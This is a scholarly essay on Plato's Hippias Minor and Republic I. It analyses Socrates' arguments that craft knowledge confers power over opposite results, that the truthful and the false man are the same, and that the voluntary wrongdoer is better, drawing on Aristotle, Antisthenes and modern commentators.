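# Craft knowledge as a capacity for opposites in Plato's Hippias Minor and Republic I

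## The two dialogues and the terms of the argument

The *Hippias Minor* and the first book of the *Republic* are dialogues by the Athenian philosopher Plato (about 428 to 348 BCE). The main speaker in both is Socrates, Plato's teacher. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that a person who lies or does wrong knowingly is better than one who does so in ignorance. In *Republic* I, he argues that whoever is cleverest at guarding a thing is also cleverest at stealing it. He concludes that if justice makes a man good at keeping money safe, the just man is a kind of thief.

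Each argument rests on the fact, which few people would dispute, that a skill can produce either of two contrary results and the person who has it chooses which. The doctor who knows which dose cures also knows which dose kills, and someone who can add correctly is best able to give a wrong total on purpose. But when Socrates extends this to justice, the good person seems to be the one best equipped to do wrong, and someone who does wrong knowingly seems better than someone who does it by mistake. According to a 2015 review of *Platons 'Hippias Minor'*, a German commentary, the *Hippias Minor* puzzles readers because Socrates argues against common sense and appears to contradict what he maintains in Plato's other early works.

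Socrates here means Plato's character. How closely he resembles the man Athens executed in 399 BCE is disputed, but these arguments do not depend on the answer.

### Hippias and Eudicus

Plato's *Hippias Minor*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1926, has three speakers: Socrates, Hippias and Eudicus. Hippias of Elis was a sophist, one of the travelling teachers who charged fees for lessons in rhetoric, mathematics and other subjects. When the dialogue opens, he has just finished a public lecture on Homer and most of the crowd has left. Eudicus, who admires Hippias, asks Socrates why he has said nothing about the lecture. Socrates recalls that Eudicus' father used to say the *Iliad* was better than the *Odyssey* by as much as Achilles was better than Odysseus, and he asks Hippias which of the two heroes he thinks is the better man. Hippias replies that Homer made Achilles the bravest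 of the Greeks at Troy, Nestor the wisest and Odysseus the wiliest, and he soon explains that by "wily" he means false. The discussion of lying starts from that answer. Eudicus says little afterwards, but when Hippias loses patience and complains that Socrates only makes trouble, Eudicus reminds Hippias of his promise to answer anyone's questions and holds him to it.

Hippias was famous for the range of his skills. Socrates recalls hearing him boast that he once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself: an engraved ring, sandals, a cloak and tunic, and a girdle in the costliest Persian style. He also brought epics, tragedies and dithyrambs he had written, and claimed an art of memory, which Socrates pretends to have almost forgotten. Because of this boast, Socrates can draw on many crafts in his argument, and Hippias cannot plead ignorance of any of them.

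Ravi Sharma, whose Oxford commentary came out in 2025, thinks Plato chose Hippias for this range, because a man who has mastered every craft turns out to have no developed idea of a moral one. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2026), reviewing Sharma's *Plato's Hippias Minor*, suggests that Plato may also have wanted Hippias as an interpreter of Homer. The Victorian historian George Grote, in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates*, disliked the portrait because Plato describes Hippias as accomplished and successful yet has him say vain and silly things. Grote's complaint has some bearing on the argument, since Hippias concedes a good deal under questioning, and the assent of a character whom Plato is mocking is poor evidence that a step is sound.

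### The house in the Piraeus

Socrates narrates the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). He has walked down to the Piraeus, the harbour of Athens, to see a new festival. As he heads home, Polemarchus and some friends catch up with him and jokingly tell him that he must either overpower them or stay. At the house he talks with Polemarchus' father Cephalus, who is old and rich. Cephalus values money chiefly because it lets a good man die without having cheated anyone, even unintentionally, and without owing a sacrifice to a god or a debt to a man.

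Socrates takes this up and asks whether justice is telling the truth and giving back what one has received. He gives the example of a friend who lends you weapons while sane and asks for them back after going mad. It would be wrong either to return them or to tell him only the truth. Cephalus agrees and leaves to attend to a sacrifice, handing the argument over to his son.

Polemarchus appeals to the poet Simonides, who held that justice is rendering to each person his due. Under questioning, he restates this as a familiar Greek rule, to benefit friends and harm enemies. Socrates tests the rule by comparing the just man with the physician and the ship's pilot, which leads him to the claim that a good guardian is also a good thief. Later Thrasymachus of Chalcedon, another sophist, bursts into the conversation "like a wild beast" and declares that justice is nothing but the advantage of the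 stronger. Socrates' argument with him fills the rest of Book I, and the next nine books discuss whether justice is good for the person who has it.

Readers have long connected the passages in the *Hippias Minor* and *Republic* I. In a note on the guardian and the thief, Shorey refers to the *Hippias Minor* and gives the principle common to both: "The arts are faculties of opposites." He thought Plato had deliberately put a fallacy in each passage.

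### Dates, page numbers and authorship

Neither work can be dated exactly. Scholars usually place the *Hippias Minor* among Plato's earliest writings, in the 390s or 380s BCE, and the finished *Republic* around 375. Book I, however, has much in common with the early dialogues. Wolfsdorf, in *Trials of Reason*, groups it with them, while allowing that scholars still debate whether Plato wrote it separately and well before the rest. Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, observes that only the *Laws* has strong independent evidence for its place in the sequence, which is very late, and that the usual order depends largely on similarities of style and doctrine. An interpretation that needs Plato to have changed his mind between the *Hippias Minor* and *Republic* I therefore relies on a weakly supported chronology.

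Scholars cite Plato by the pages of the edition that Henri Estienne (Stephanus in Latin) printed in 1578. Each page is divided into sections lettered a to e, and modern editions print the page numbers in the margin, so a reader can find a reference such as 366b in any of them. Estienne numbered his three volumes separately, so a citation also needs the dialogue's title. Both the *Hippias Minor* and the *Republic*, for example, have a page 375. The *Hippias Minor* runs from 363a to 376c. Its argument about lying begins at 365d, a dispute over Homer at 369b, the argument about voluntary wrongdoing at 373c, and a short final argument about justice at 375d. *Republic* I runs from 327a to 354c, and the passage on the guardian and the thief is at 333e–334b.

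Some readers have found the conclusion of the *Hippias Minor* so odd that they doubted Plato wrote it. The main evidence that he did comes from Aristotle, who spent some twenty years in Plato's school. In a chapter of the *Metaphysics* on the meanings of "false", Aristotle objects to "the proof in the Hippias that the same man is false and true", and then discusses the example of a man who limps on purpose. Both the proof and the example come from the *Hippias Minor*, not the longer *Hippias Major*, which is also attributed to Plato but whose authorship scholars still dispute. Aristotle's Greek gives the title but no author; the translator added "Plato" in the English version. The citation therefore doesn't strictly rule out the proposal that Antisthenes, another follower of Socrates, wrote the dialogue, but most scholars think it settles the question in Plato's favour.

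### Craft, power and the voluntary

The Greek word *technē*, translated here as "craft", covers medicine, navigation, arithmetic and shoemaking. Tsouna (2022), in *Socrates and Critias Debate the Technê Analogy*, sets out what Socrates expects of a craft. It has its own subject matter, as medicine has health, and its own characteristic work. Its practitioner follows rules and methods, can explain the reasons for what he does, and so can presumably teach someone else. Socrates also assumes that crafts are useful, so one can always ask what good a craft does.

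*Epistēmē*, "knowledge", often means much the same as *technē*, "craft". Tsouna finds Socrates using the two words interchangeably in the *Charmides*, a dialogue about temperance, and he also switches between them in the *Hippias Minor*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* warns against assuming, as modern readers may, that the Greek words separate theoretical knowledge from practical craft. Later in the *Republic*, Plato uses *epistēmē* for an infallible grasp of the Forms, which are unchanging objects. Hippias does not need that kind of knowledge to multiply three by seven hundred.

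Socrates defines power (*dynamis*). A man has the power to do a thing if he "does what he wishes at the time when he wishes", leaving aside illness and similar obstacles. For example, Hippias can write the name "Socrates" whenever he likes. Socrates makes power depend on a wish but does not specify which wishes a person has, and this omission has important consequences. Applied to craft, the definition gives what Sharma calls the bivalence thesis, that whoever has a skill can perform well or badly at will within its field.

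A person acts voluntarily (*hekōn*) when they do something because they wish to and could have done otherwise, and involuntarily (*akōn*) when they do it through ignorance or inability. Other translators use "willingly" or "deliberately" for *hekōn*. Hannan prefers "voluntarily" because "willingly" hints at a theory of the will, which she does not find prominent in Plato, and "deliberately" overemphasizes intention. In everyday Greek the distinction had moral significance, which Hippias relies on when he protests that the laws treat voluntary wrongs much more harshly than involuntary ones.

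Sharma thinks that Socrates uses the words in a special sense, on which the willing wrongdoer is better, and that the two men disagree partly because they mean different things. The Bryn Mawr reviewer wanted more proof that Plato was concerned with this difference in usage. The possibility is still worth remembering, because a runner who loses a race voluntarily and a man who commits a crime voluntarily may not have done the same sort of thing.

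The Greek words *agathos* ("good") and *aretē* (usually translated "virtue") apply more widely than their English counterparts do in moral contexts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Socrates' contemporaries used *aretē* of any excellence that leads to success. In *Republic* I, Socrates discusses the *aretē* of horses and dogs before that of human beings. English speakers distinguish being good at something from being good, but a Greek speaker could naturally use the same adjective of a good runner and a good man. The vocabulary therefore makes it easy to miss that when Hippias grants that the man who runs slowly on purpose is the better runner, he may have conceded something only about running and nothing about the man.

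### Questioning and the two Socratic claims

Socrates seldom lectures in these works. He asks for short answers, in a procedure scholars call the elenchus, or refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his partner must say what he himself believes, and the partner, not the audience, judges the result. Socrates gets him to agree to a series of premises, often by going through examples and asking for the general rule behind them, and then shows that the premises conflict with what the partner said at the start. Early in the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates sets Homer aside because nobody can ask the poet what he meant, so Hippias must answer for both of them.

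Some premises rest only on the partner's assent, so we cannot simply attribute the conclusions to Socrates. He has shown, first of all, that Hippias or Polemarchus holds inconsistent beliefs. Polemarchus roughly acknowledges this when, told that justice is a kind of stealing, he says he no longer knows what he meant. Scholars disagree about how much more the method can establish. Hugh Benson holds that it may show only that a partner is confused. Gregory Vlastos argued that Socrates had grounds for trusting those of his own beliefs that he had often tested and never seen refuted. The *Hippias Minor* is hard to fit to either view because Socrates says there, speaking for himself, that voluntary wrongdoers seem to him better than involuntary ones, and then adds that he sometimes thinks the opposite.

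Elsewhere Plato has Socrates make two claims that bear directly on both passages. The first is that virtue is knowledge, so that to be just, brave or temperate is to know something, perhaps much as a doctor knows medicine. Many scholars now suspect that Socrates uses the comparison with craft mainly to embarrass people who claimed to teach virtue, so he may not accept it himself.

The other claim, the Socratic denial, is that no one does wrong voluntarily. Socrates makes it in the *Apology* (26a) and the *Protagoras* (345e), and it appears again in the late *Laws*. The reasoning is that every wrong act involves some failure to know, and people act involuntarily when they act in ignorance, so a wrongdoer needs teaching more than punishment. Hannan points out that neither claim is a paradox in the logical sense. Most readers have instead found them plainly false, since people often seem to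 give in to temptation or act from malice.

If virtue is knowledge and, like a craft, covers opposites, then the just person knows how to act both justly and unjustly, and can do either whenever he wishes. If he ever acted unjustly, he would do so voluntarily, since neither ignorance nor inability could be the cause. Socrates denies that anyone voluntarily acts unjustly, but his own account of virtue seems to describe such a person.

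These premises give the just person only the ability to do injustice, and people have many abilities they never wish to use. But something has to explain why he never wishes to do injustice. As Hannan argues, ordinary craft knowledge cannot explain this, because a physician may understand poisons perfectly and still want to poison someone.

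## Why the expert is the best liar

Hippias calls Odysseus *polytropos*, "of many turns", the word Homer uses of him in the first line of the *Odyssey*. Lampert, in *Socrates' Defense of Polytropic Odysseus* (2002), gives its basic sense as much-travelled or much-wandering, but when Hippias uses it, it also suggests someone wily and shifty. Socrates pretends not to understand the word and asks whether Homer hasn't made Achilles wily too. Hippias replies that Achilles is the simplest and most truthful of men. As proof he recites from Book 9 of the *Iliad*, where Achilles has withdrawn from the fighting after a quarrel with Agamemnon, the Greek commander, and Odysseus has come to persuade him to return. Achilles answers that he hates like the gates of Hades the man "who hides one thing in his heart and says another". Hippias leaves out one line of the speech and changes two others. Stefou,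 in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, reports that some scholars think Plato had a different text of Homer, while others think he is making fun of Hippias' memory.

Socrates then turns this remark about two heroes into a general claim. He says Homer apparently thought that a truthful person and a false person are two different people, and he asks whether Hippias agrees. Hippias does, and adds that the two are complete opposites. Socrates sets out to refute this claim.

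### The argument in ten steps

Hippias agrees to almost everything in a word or two, so the argument is easy to lose in the dialogue. Its steps are these:

1. False people have the power to do many things, and especially to deceive (365d).
2. They deceive by shrewdness and intelligence, and they know what they are doing (365e).
3. They are therefore wise in the things they are false about. False people are those who are wise and powerful at saying false things (366a–b).
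4. Someone who is ignorant and lacks the power to say false things is not a false person (366b).
5. A person has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes (366b–c).
6. The expert in arithmetic has the most power to give true answers about it (366c–d).
7. The expert also has the most power to give false answers, because an ignorant person who wants to say something false may hit on the truth by accident (366e–367a).
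8. Some people are false about arithmetic (367a–b).
9. By step 4, a person who is false about arithmetic must have the power to say false things about it. By step 7, the expert has that power. So the false person is the expert (367b–c).
10. By step 6, the expert is also the truthful person. So the truthful person and the false person are the same, and neither is better than the other (367c–d).

Socrates repeats the reasoning for geometry and astronomy, then invites Hippias to search all the crafts, including the many he practises himself, for a case in which the truthful person and the false one are different people. Hippias says he can't think of one, "not now offhand". Socrates tells him he never will, and concludes that if Odysseus was false he was also truthful, and if Achilles was truthful he was also false, so Homer's two heroes are alike.

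Two of these steps are weaker than Hippias notices. In step 3, Socrates asks whether false people are wise, and Hippias answers that they are wise "in just this, deception". Socrates restates this as wisdom in the things they are false about, which is a different claim. A quack who sells useless pills may be very good at deceiving people but know nothing about medicine. He understands his customers, but that would not help him tell the truth about the pills. Socrates needs the liar to know the subject he lies about, because only that knowledge would also make him the best person to tell the truth.

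Step 9 has a different fault, which Charles Kahn identified in *Plato and the Socratic Dialogue*. As Stefou reports his view, Hippias has agreed that the ability to lie is necessary for being a liar, and Socrates leads him to treat it as sufficient. Only people who can swim win swimming races, but most people who can swim have never won one. Steps 4 and 7 support at most the claim that anyone who is false about arithmetic is good at it. To show that the truthful person and the false person are the same, Socrates also needs the converse, that anyone good at arithmetic is false about it, which these steps don't support. He is more careful with geometry and astronomy. *If* anyone is false about diagrams, he says, it will be the good geometer. That could be true even if every geometer who ever lived was honest.

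### Ten questions and one sum

Step 7 is the most original part of the argument, and a numerical example shows how far it is true. If someone wants to answer ten yes/no questions about arithmetic falsely, an expert can do it whenever she likes, because she knows the right answers and can give the opposite each time. A person who knows nothing has to guess. He has a one in two chance of being wrong on each question, and so a one in 1,024 chance of being wrong on all ten. On average he will give five true answers by accident. If he wanted to get all ten right, his chance would also be one in 1,024. His ignorance makes him equally unlikely to succeed at either, which is what Socrates means when he says that the same person has most power over truth and over falsehood.

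Someone with firm but mistaken opinions is even worse at lying. If he has all ten answers the wrong way round and tries to lie about each one, he tells the truth ten times.

But Socrates' own example is an open sum rather than a yes/no question. He asks Hippias for three times seven hundred, which is 2,100, and nearly every other answer one could give is false. Someone who picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10,000 will say something false 9,999 times in 10,000. Even over ten such sums, he will avoid the truth every time in about 999 trials out of 1,000. Socrates is therefore wrong to say that the ignorant man would *often* blunder into the truth here. The expert has almost no advantage at saying false things, although her advantage at saying true ones is as large as ever. She also knows which wrong answers look plausible, since a customer might accept 2,400 but not 6. That makes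 her better at being believed, but step 7 concerns only whether the answer is false.

A further limit is that a liar in the ordinary sense only needs to believe that his statement is false. Suppose a customer is owed three times seven hundred, which a clerk wrongly thinks is 2,400. Hoping to cheat him, the clerk says the total is 2,100. His statement is true, but he meant to deceive, and the customer would have good reason not to trust him again. To lie in this sense, a person needs only an opinion and a willingness to contradict it.

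The Greek makes it easy to confuse lying with saying something false. *Pseudesthai* can mean either, and *pseudēs*, "false", can describe a liar or a mistaken statement. Gregory Vlastos, whom Stefou cites, pointed out that a person who makes false statements need not intend anyone to believe them. Expertise gives the expert control over whether her statements are true. An ordinary liar can do without that control, but it matters a great deal to someone whose plan fails unless the answer is actually wrong, such as a saboteur who supplies figures for a bridge.

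### Being able to lie and being a liar

None of this answers most readers' first objection, which is that calling someone false means he tends to deceive people, not that he could. Take two accountants who are equally good at their work. One has never falsified a return, and the other does it whenever he thinks he will get away with it. By Socrates' reasoning, each is both truthful and false, since each can produce an honest return or a dishonest one. This description leaves out whether the accountant actually falsifies returns, which anyone choosing one would want to know.

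Aristotle makes this objection in the chapter of the *Metaphysics* (Δ.29) that mentions the dialogue. He defines a false man as one who is "ready at and fond of" false accounts for their own sake, and who is good at getting others to accept them. He says the proof in the *Hippias* misleads because it takes the false man to be the one who *can* deceive. He also objects to the claim that the willing wrongdoer is better. Aristotle's definition includes skill but puts the liking for falsehood first. Read strictly, the words "for their own sake" would exclude a swindler who lies only for money, and also Odysseus, who generally lies to get something. The objection still holds without those words, because even a man who lies only for profit differs from one who could lie and doesn't.

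J. J. Mulhern restated the point in 1968 by contrasting *dynamis* with *tropos*, the second half of *polytropos*. He sorted the dialogue's adjectives into *tropos*-terms, which describe how someone typically acts, and *dynamis*-terms, which describe what he is able to do. Hippias first uses "false" as a *tropos*-term. According to Mulhern, it becomes just a *dynamis*-term at 366b, and the paradox depends on switching between the two, so that an arithmetician's skill counts as an ability in one line and a habit in the next. He didn't think the switch was dishonest, since Hippias had mixed the two kinds of term himself when he first compared the heroes.

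Weiss (1981), in *Ο 'Αγαθός As Ό Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor*, denied that there is any switch. (The Greek in her title means "the good man as the able man".) In her view "false" is shorthand throughout for "skilled at lying", and "truthful" for "skilled at speaking truthfully". Socrates asks what Hippias means by "false" and suggests that the false are those who are wise and powerful at saying false things, and Hippias plainly agrees. Socrates then keeps to that meaning and concludes only that the person skilled at telling the truth about a subject is also the person skilled at lying about it, which is hardly a paradox. On her reading, Socrates holds in step 4 only that ignorant people are not *skilled* at saying false things. He therefore avoids the absurd claim that they can't say false things, when they obviously do. She finds that he has a separate word, the participle *pseudomenoi*,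 for people who merely speak falsely. The fault Kahn finds in step 9 also disappears on her reading, because being able to lie at will and being skilled at lying are the same thing.

Robin Waterfield rejected the reading that the argument is wholly about ability. As Stefou summarises him, such an argument could show only that a person who can lie is better than one who can't, whereas Plato meant something more radical about people who actually use their talent for deceit. Mary Whitlock Blundell added that the lines Hippias quotes from Homer show that he was calling Odysseus a liar. In those lines, Achilles says he hates people who hide their thoughts, not everyone who is capable of it.

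Weiss seems right that the ten steps can be read as a valid argument with one meaning of "false" throughout. But the conclusion then doesn't refute what Hippias said at the beginning, because he could accept that Achilles and Odysseus are equally skilled with words and still maintain that only one of them is honest. On this reading, the shift in meaning occurs between Hippias' opening remark and the definition he accepts at 366b, and he, rather than Socrates, is responsible for allowing it.

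In his 2021 book on the *Hippias Minor*, reviewed in VoegelinView's *A Play on Words*, Zenon Culverhouse makes the wish to deceive part of the power to deceive. He argues that a false person has this power only if nothing outside prevents him, he knows that what he says is false, he knows what he is doing, and he wants to speak falsely. He too rejects the charge of equivocation. The fourth condition is hard to find in the definition at 366b–c, since a person who can do a thing *when* he wishes still has the power when he doesn't wish to use it. But Culverhouse also asks what in a knowledge of arithmetic could give someone a reason to answer falsely. Such knowledge gives him no reason to answer either falsely or truthfully.

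### Antisthenes on the same word

Antisthenes, another follower of Socrates and some twenty years older than Plato, also argued about *polytropos*. His defence of Odysseus survives because Porphyry, a philosopher of the third century CE, reported it, and Dotto (2025), in *Odisseu πολυτροποσ*, translates it and comments on it. Antisthenes begins by noting that Homer never calls Achilles, Ajax or Nestor *polytropos*, and that Achilles detests people who hide what they think (he quotes the same passage as Hippias), so the word looks like an insult. He answers that *tropos* can refer to a person's character or to a way of using speech. He argues that Odysseus is wise rather than shifty, and that wise men, in the translation by Sententiae Antiquae in *Many Meanings for Many-Wayed* (2017), "know how to speak the same thought in different ways". The text then compares Pythagoras, who gave different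 speeches to children, women, rulers and young men, and doctors, who vary the treatment to suit the patient, though the remark about Pythagoras may be Porphyry's own addition.

Antisthenes' defence of Odysseus is safer than the one Socrates offers. A speaker who puts one true thought in several ways has not lied, so Antisthenes can praise Odysseus' skill without praising deceit. Socrates accepts that it is a skill at deceiving and says that the truthful man has it too.

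Antisthenes' distinction between character and skill in speaking is also close to the one that Mulhern accused Socrates of blurring. Lévystone (2005), in *La figure d'Ulysse chez les Socratiques*, argues that Plato has the same two senses in view, but that Antisthenes tries to separate them while Plato's Socrates exploits the ambiguity to confuse Hippias. If Antisthenes wrote first, which Dotto thinks quite plausible but not certain, Plato had probably seen someone distinguish character from skill in discussing this very word, and it would be hard to believe that he confused them by accident.

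### What Achilles told Odysseus and Ajax

Hippias offers to prove in a long speech that Homer made Achilles the better man, but Socrates quotes Homer first. Soon after declaring that he hates deceivers, Achilles tells Odysseus that he will sail the next morning and, with a fair wind, reach home in Phthia on the third day. He had already told Agamemnon in Book 1, in front of the whole army, that he was going home. Yet he never drags a ship down to the water. Later in Book 9 he tells Ajax instead that he will stay out of the fighting until Hector, the Trojan champion, has fought his way to the ships. Socrates concludes that Achilles is the real trickster, and such a good one that he contradicts himself in front of Odysseus without Odysseus noticing. He adds that Odysseus never lies. This is true at best of the *Iliad*, and Weiss remarks that Hippias could easily have cited lies from the *Odyssey*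 if Plato had let him.

A man who says he will leave and then stays has not necessarily lied. He may have meant it and changed his mind, and Achilles' old tutor Phoenix pleads with him at length between his two answers. Hippias offers a similar defense, that Achilles spoke falsely "not by design, but against his will" because the army's misfortunes forced him to stay and help. He says Achilles told Ajax a different story out of goodness of heart, whereas Odysseus speaks by design whether what he says is true or false. The manuscripts differ on the motive Hippias gives here, some reading *eunoia*, "kindness", and others *euētheia*, "simplicity", which Lampert prefers. Kindness would excuse Achilles by his good intentions, while simplicity would suggest that he hardly noticed the contradiction.

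Either way, Hippias has put himself in a difficult position. By his account Odysseus controls both his true and his false statements and Achilles doesn't, so by the definition at 366b–c Odysseus has the power. Weiss accepts this and holds that Achilles shows an inability to tell the truth when he wishes. That seems harsh, because Socrates made an exception for illness and similar obstacles, and a man whose plans are overtaken by a military disaster has not shown any lack of skill at telling the truth. Weiss thinks the exception doesn't cover Achilles, but Achilles is surely closer to the sick man than to someone who can't multiply.

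Socrates then concludes that Odysseus is better than Achilles. He says they have just found that those who speak falsely on purpose are better than those who do so unintentionally (371e), but they had not found this. Hippias had agreed that the person who can give a wrong total whenever he likes is the best at arithmetic, and that the truthful man and the false man are the same, which would make neither better than the other.

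## Why the voluntary wrongdoer comes out better

Hippias objects to the conclusion but doesn't notice the slip. He asks how people who do wrong and cause harm on purpose could be better than people who do so without meaning to. He says that we readily forgive a man who did wrong or said something false unknowingly, and that the laws are "much more severe" on those who did it voluntarily (371e–372a).

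This protest also widens the subject from people who say false things to people who do wrong, and Weiss points out that Hippias, not Socrates, makes this change. Socrates accepts it and says that voluntary wrongdoers seem to him better than involuntary ones, though he blames the earlier argument for this opinion and compares it to an attack of illness. When Hippias accuses him of making trouble, Socrates replies that he doesn't do it voluntarily, since then he would be "wise and clever", and that Hippias ought to forgive him because Hippias thinks people should forgive involuntary offences.

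In this joke Plato combines the two men's views without contradiction. The voluntary troublemaker would be cleverer, and the involuntary one deserves forgiveness. Hannan argues that the views are compatible in general and conflict only over justice. Medicine supports her argument. A doctor who poisons a patient on purpose may know more medicine than one who gets the dose wrong, and we punish him more heavily partly because he could have given the right dose. Hippias' appeal to the law is therefore no objection to the claim that the voluntary wrongdoer is abler, though it is a much better objection to the claim that he is more just.

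In *Laws*, which Plato wrote near the end of his life, the main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, admits that all injustice is involuntary and then asks whether a lawgiver should still punish voluntary crimes more heavily. *Two Related Contradictions in Laws IX* (2003) argues that the Athenian's view requires heavier penalties for voluntary harm. The Athenian distinguishes injury from injustice, so a man can injure someone on purpose even if nobody is unjust on purpose. Hannan suggests another way to keep the two grades of offence. Someone who leaves a restaurant wrongly believing she has paid is ignorant of a fact. If she knows she hasn't paid, then on the Socratic view she is ignorant of what justice requires, and a court could treat that ignorance as more serious. But few courts would say that someone who knowingly leaves without paying does so involuntarily, at least in Hippias's sense.

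### From running to the soul

Socrates starts with running (373c–374a). A good runner runs well and a bad one badly, and in a race, running fast is running well. Hippias agrees that someone who runs slowly voluntarily is a better runner than someone who does so involuntarily. Socrates then gets him to say that running is a kind of doing, and that anyone who runs slowly in a race therefore performs a "bad and disgraceful act". The good runner performs it voluntarily and the bad runner involuntarily. When Socrates asks whether the involuntary one is then worse, Hippias answers, "Yes, in running."

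Socrates compares two runners, one who runs slowly on purpose and one who cannot help it, and judges the first to be the better runner. Running slowly in a race is still bad, whichever of them does it. Weiss complains that some editors and commentators make Socrates say instead that it is better to do wrong on purpose than by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarizes the dialogue that way, but nothing in the argument supports this reading.

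The comparison depends on a change in what "good runner" means. Socrates began by saying that a good runner runs well, but someone who runs slowly on purpose isn't running well. Weiss observes that Socrates ends up with another definition, on which the good runner is the one who runs slowly on purpose. The two definitions are consistent only if a good runner is someone *able* to run well. Suppose two people each run 100 metres in 20 seconds, and one of them could have done it in 12. He is the better runner because he could have run faster. When the runners' times differ, being slow on purpose proves very little about who is better. A man whose best time is 18 seconds can take 40 whenever he likes, and he is still a worse runner than a sprinter who was trying for 11 seconds and managed only 14.

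*Being Good at Being Bad* (2022) states that, in any activity that can go well or badly, those who err on purpose are better at it than those who err by accident. Taken literally, this principle is too strong, since a beginner can miss a target on purpose by shooting into the ground, and a champion sometimes misses by accident in a gust of wind. The principle holds when the person who errs on purpose could have succeeded and the person who errs by accident could not.

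After running, the cases come quickly. In each one Socrates asks whether it is better for the thing to go badly voluntarily or involuntarily.

| Passage | What goes badly | Hippias' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 374a | A wrestler takes a fall | Voluntarily, "as it seems" |
| 374a–b | The body performs a weak or ugly feat | Agrees |
| 374b–c | The body takes an ungraceful posture | Agrees |
| 374c | A voice sings out of tune | Agrees |
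| 374c–d | Feet limp | Would choose feet that limp voluntarily |
| 374d | Eyes see dimly | Agrees, "in matters of that sort" |
| 374e | A man steers badly with a rudder, or misuses a bow, lyre or flute | Agrees |
| 375a | A rider handles a horse badly | Agrees |
| 375a–b | An archer's soul misses the mark | Agrees, "in the case of archery" |
| 375b | A doctor's soul harms patients | Agrees |
| 375b–c | A musician's soul plays badly, and so on for all the arts and sciences | "Apparently" |
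| 375c | Slaves' souls make mistakes and do mischief | Agrees |
| 375c–d | One's own soul does evil | Refuses |

Readers of Fowler's translation may not see that the later cases form one series, because he translates the same Greek word, *psychē*, as "spirit" for the horse, "mind" for the archer, the doctor and the slaves, and "soul" for the just person.

Hippias is most careful when the example is archery. Socrates asks which soul is better for an archer, then asks, without mentioning archery, whether the soul that errs involuntarily is worse. Hippias restores the restriction: "Yes, certainly, in the use of the bow," in Benjamin Jowett's translation. He is less careful about medicine, the first case in which Socrates mentions harm to another person. When Socrates finally asks about one's own soul, he names no craft, so Hippias has no restriction to add. Hippias answers that it would be terrible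 if those who do wrong voluntarily were better.

By then Socrates has also stopped asking who is better and started asking what Hippias would rather have. Weiss notes that the only people he considers are the runner, the wrestler and others who exercise the body. He then turns to voices, feet, rudders, horses and souls. She adds that Hippias might not have known what to say if Socrates had asked him to choose between a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug on purpose and one who does it by mistake. The question about souls is easier to answer, because a soul that can do whatever it wishes sounds like a good thing to have.

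Whether voluntary failure shows that a tool or a soul is good depends a good deal on whose wishes it follows. A rudder has no wishes of its own and turns as the helmsman wants. Slaves do have wishes, and Hippias agrees too quickly that those who err voluntarily are better. A cook who ruins dinner on purpose is more skilled than one who burns everything by accident, but the owner may well prefer the clumsy one, who is at least trying. One's own soul has no separate owner to give it orders, and what it wishes is a large part of what makes it good or bad.

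### Limping on purpose

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls the superiority of the willing wrongdoer a false result of induction (reasoning from examples to a general rule), and he thinks the examples are misleading. He says that by "limping", for instance, Plato means "mimicking a limp". A man who was willingly lame would presumably be worse than one who was unwillingly lame, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of moral character.

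When Socrates asks about feet that limp voluntarily, Hippias thinks only of someone like an actor, who has sound feet and pretends to limp. A man who maims his own foot to escape military service also limps by choice, but his foot is as bad as any other lame foot, and his choice counts against him as well. The question about eyes is ambiguous in the same way, since a man can squint on purpose or blind himself on purpose.

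The comparison with justice would hold only if an unjust act were like the actor's limp, so that a person could do it and remain as just as before. An actor who takes a purse on stage and returns it afterwards has mimicked a theft without doing any injustice, but if he keeps the purse, he has actually stolen it.

Weiss thinks Aristotle's criticism is somewhat weaker because Socrates is comparing wrongdoers, not wrong acts, so the willing wrongdoer is just the person able to do wrong. She also accuses Aristotle of mixing up the dialogue's arguments, and he does list the claim about willing wrongdoers as if the earlier proof about liars had relied on it. But her reply doesn't address the man who maimed himself, who chose his condition and can no longer walk properly. If people can become unjust in a similar way, by choices that damage their character, then the ability to do wrong doesn't distinguish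 them. This objection doesn't depend on Aristotle's own theory of why justice differs from the crafts.

### The argument about justice

Since Hippias has refused, Socrates can't reach his conclusion by adding another case. He has shown that one soul may be better than another for archery, but the same soul may be worse for medicine, and nothing follows about which is better without qualification. He needs something at which a soul as a whole can be good or bad, and he proposes justice:

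1. Justice is a power, or knowledge, or both (375d).
2. If justice is a power, the more powerful soul is more just (375e).
3. If it is knowledge, the wiser soul is more just and the more ignorant soul more unjust (375e).
4. If it is both, the soul that has both is more just (375e).
5. The more powerful and wiser soul is better, and has more power to do both fine and shameful things in every kind of action (375e–376a).
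6. When it does shameful things, it does them voluntarily, through power and craft, and one or both of these belong to justice (376a).
7. To do injustice is to do bad things, and to refrain from injustice is to do fine ones (376a).
8. So when the more powerful and better soul does injustice, it does so voluntarily, and the bad soul does so involuntarily (376a).
9. A good man is one who has a good soul, and a bad man one who has a bad soul (376b).
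10. So the person who voluntarily does shameful and unjust things, "if there be such a man", is the good man (376b).

Many readers take the condition in step 10 as a hint that Socrates doubts that such a person exists. In the online text at Perseus, step 2 begins "Then injustice is a power of the soul", where "injustice" is a misprint for "if justice". Weiss compares the result to Donald Ogden Stewart's parody of an etiquette manual, in which the perfect gentleman "never unintentionally causes pain".

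Hippias accepts step 1 at once, and W. K. C. Guthrie, whom Weiss quotes, wondered why. Socrates' list leaves out any settled wish to treat people fairly, which many would put first in describing a just person. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if people act well or badly through a craft, someone could teach them to act well, but in the *Protagoras* Socrates argues that nobody can teach virtue.

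Socrates moves too quickly in steps 2 to 4. Medicine is a kind of knowledge, but the wiser of two people need not be the better doctor, because he may be wise only about astronomy. Similarly, if justice is a kind of knowledge, only wisdom about justice will make a soul more just. Socrates could accept this correction, but he would have to drop the words "every kind of action" from step 5 and say that the soul that knows most about justice is best able to act justly or unjustly.

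That narrower claim has some merit. Just as an ignorant liar may tell the truth by accident, a man who holds back money to cheat a creditor cheats nobody if he has already paid. Hannan finds a related thought in the *Crito*, where Socrates wishes that the majority could do the greatest evils, because they could then also do the greatest goods. He says they can do neither and act haphazardly.

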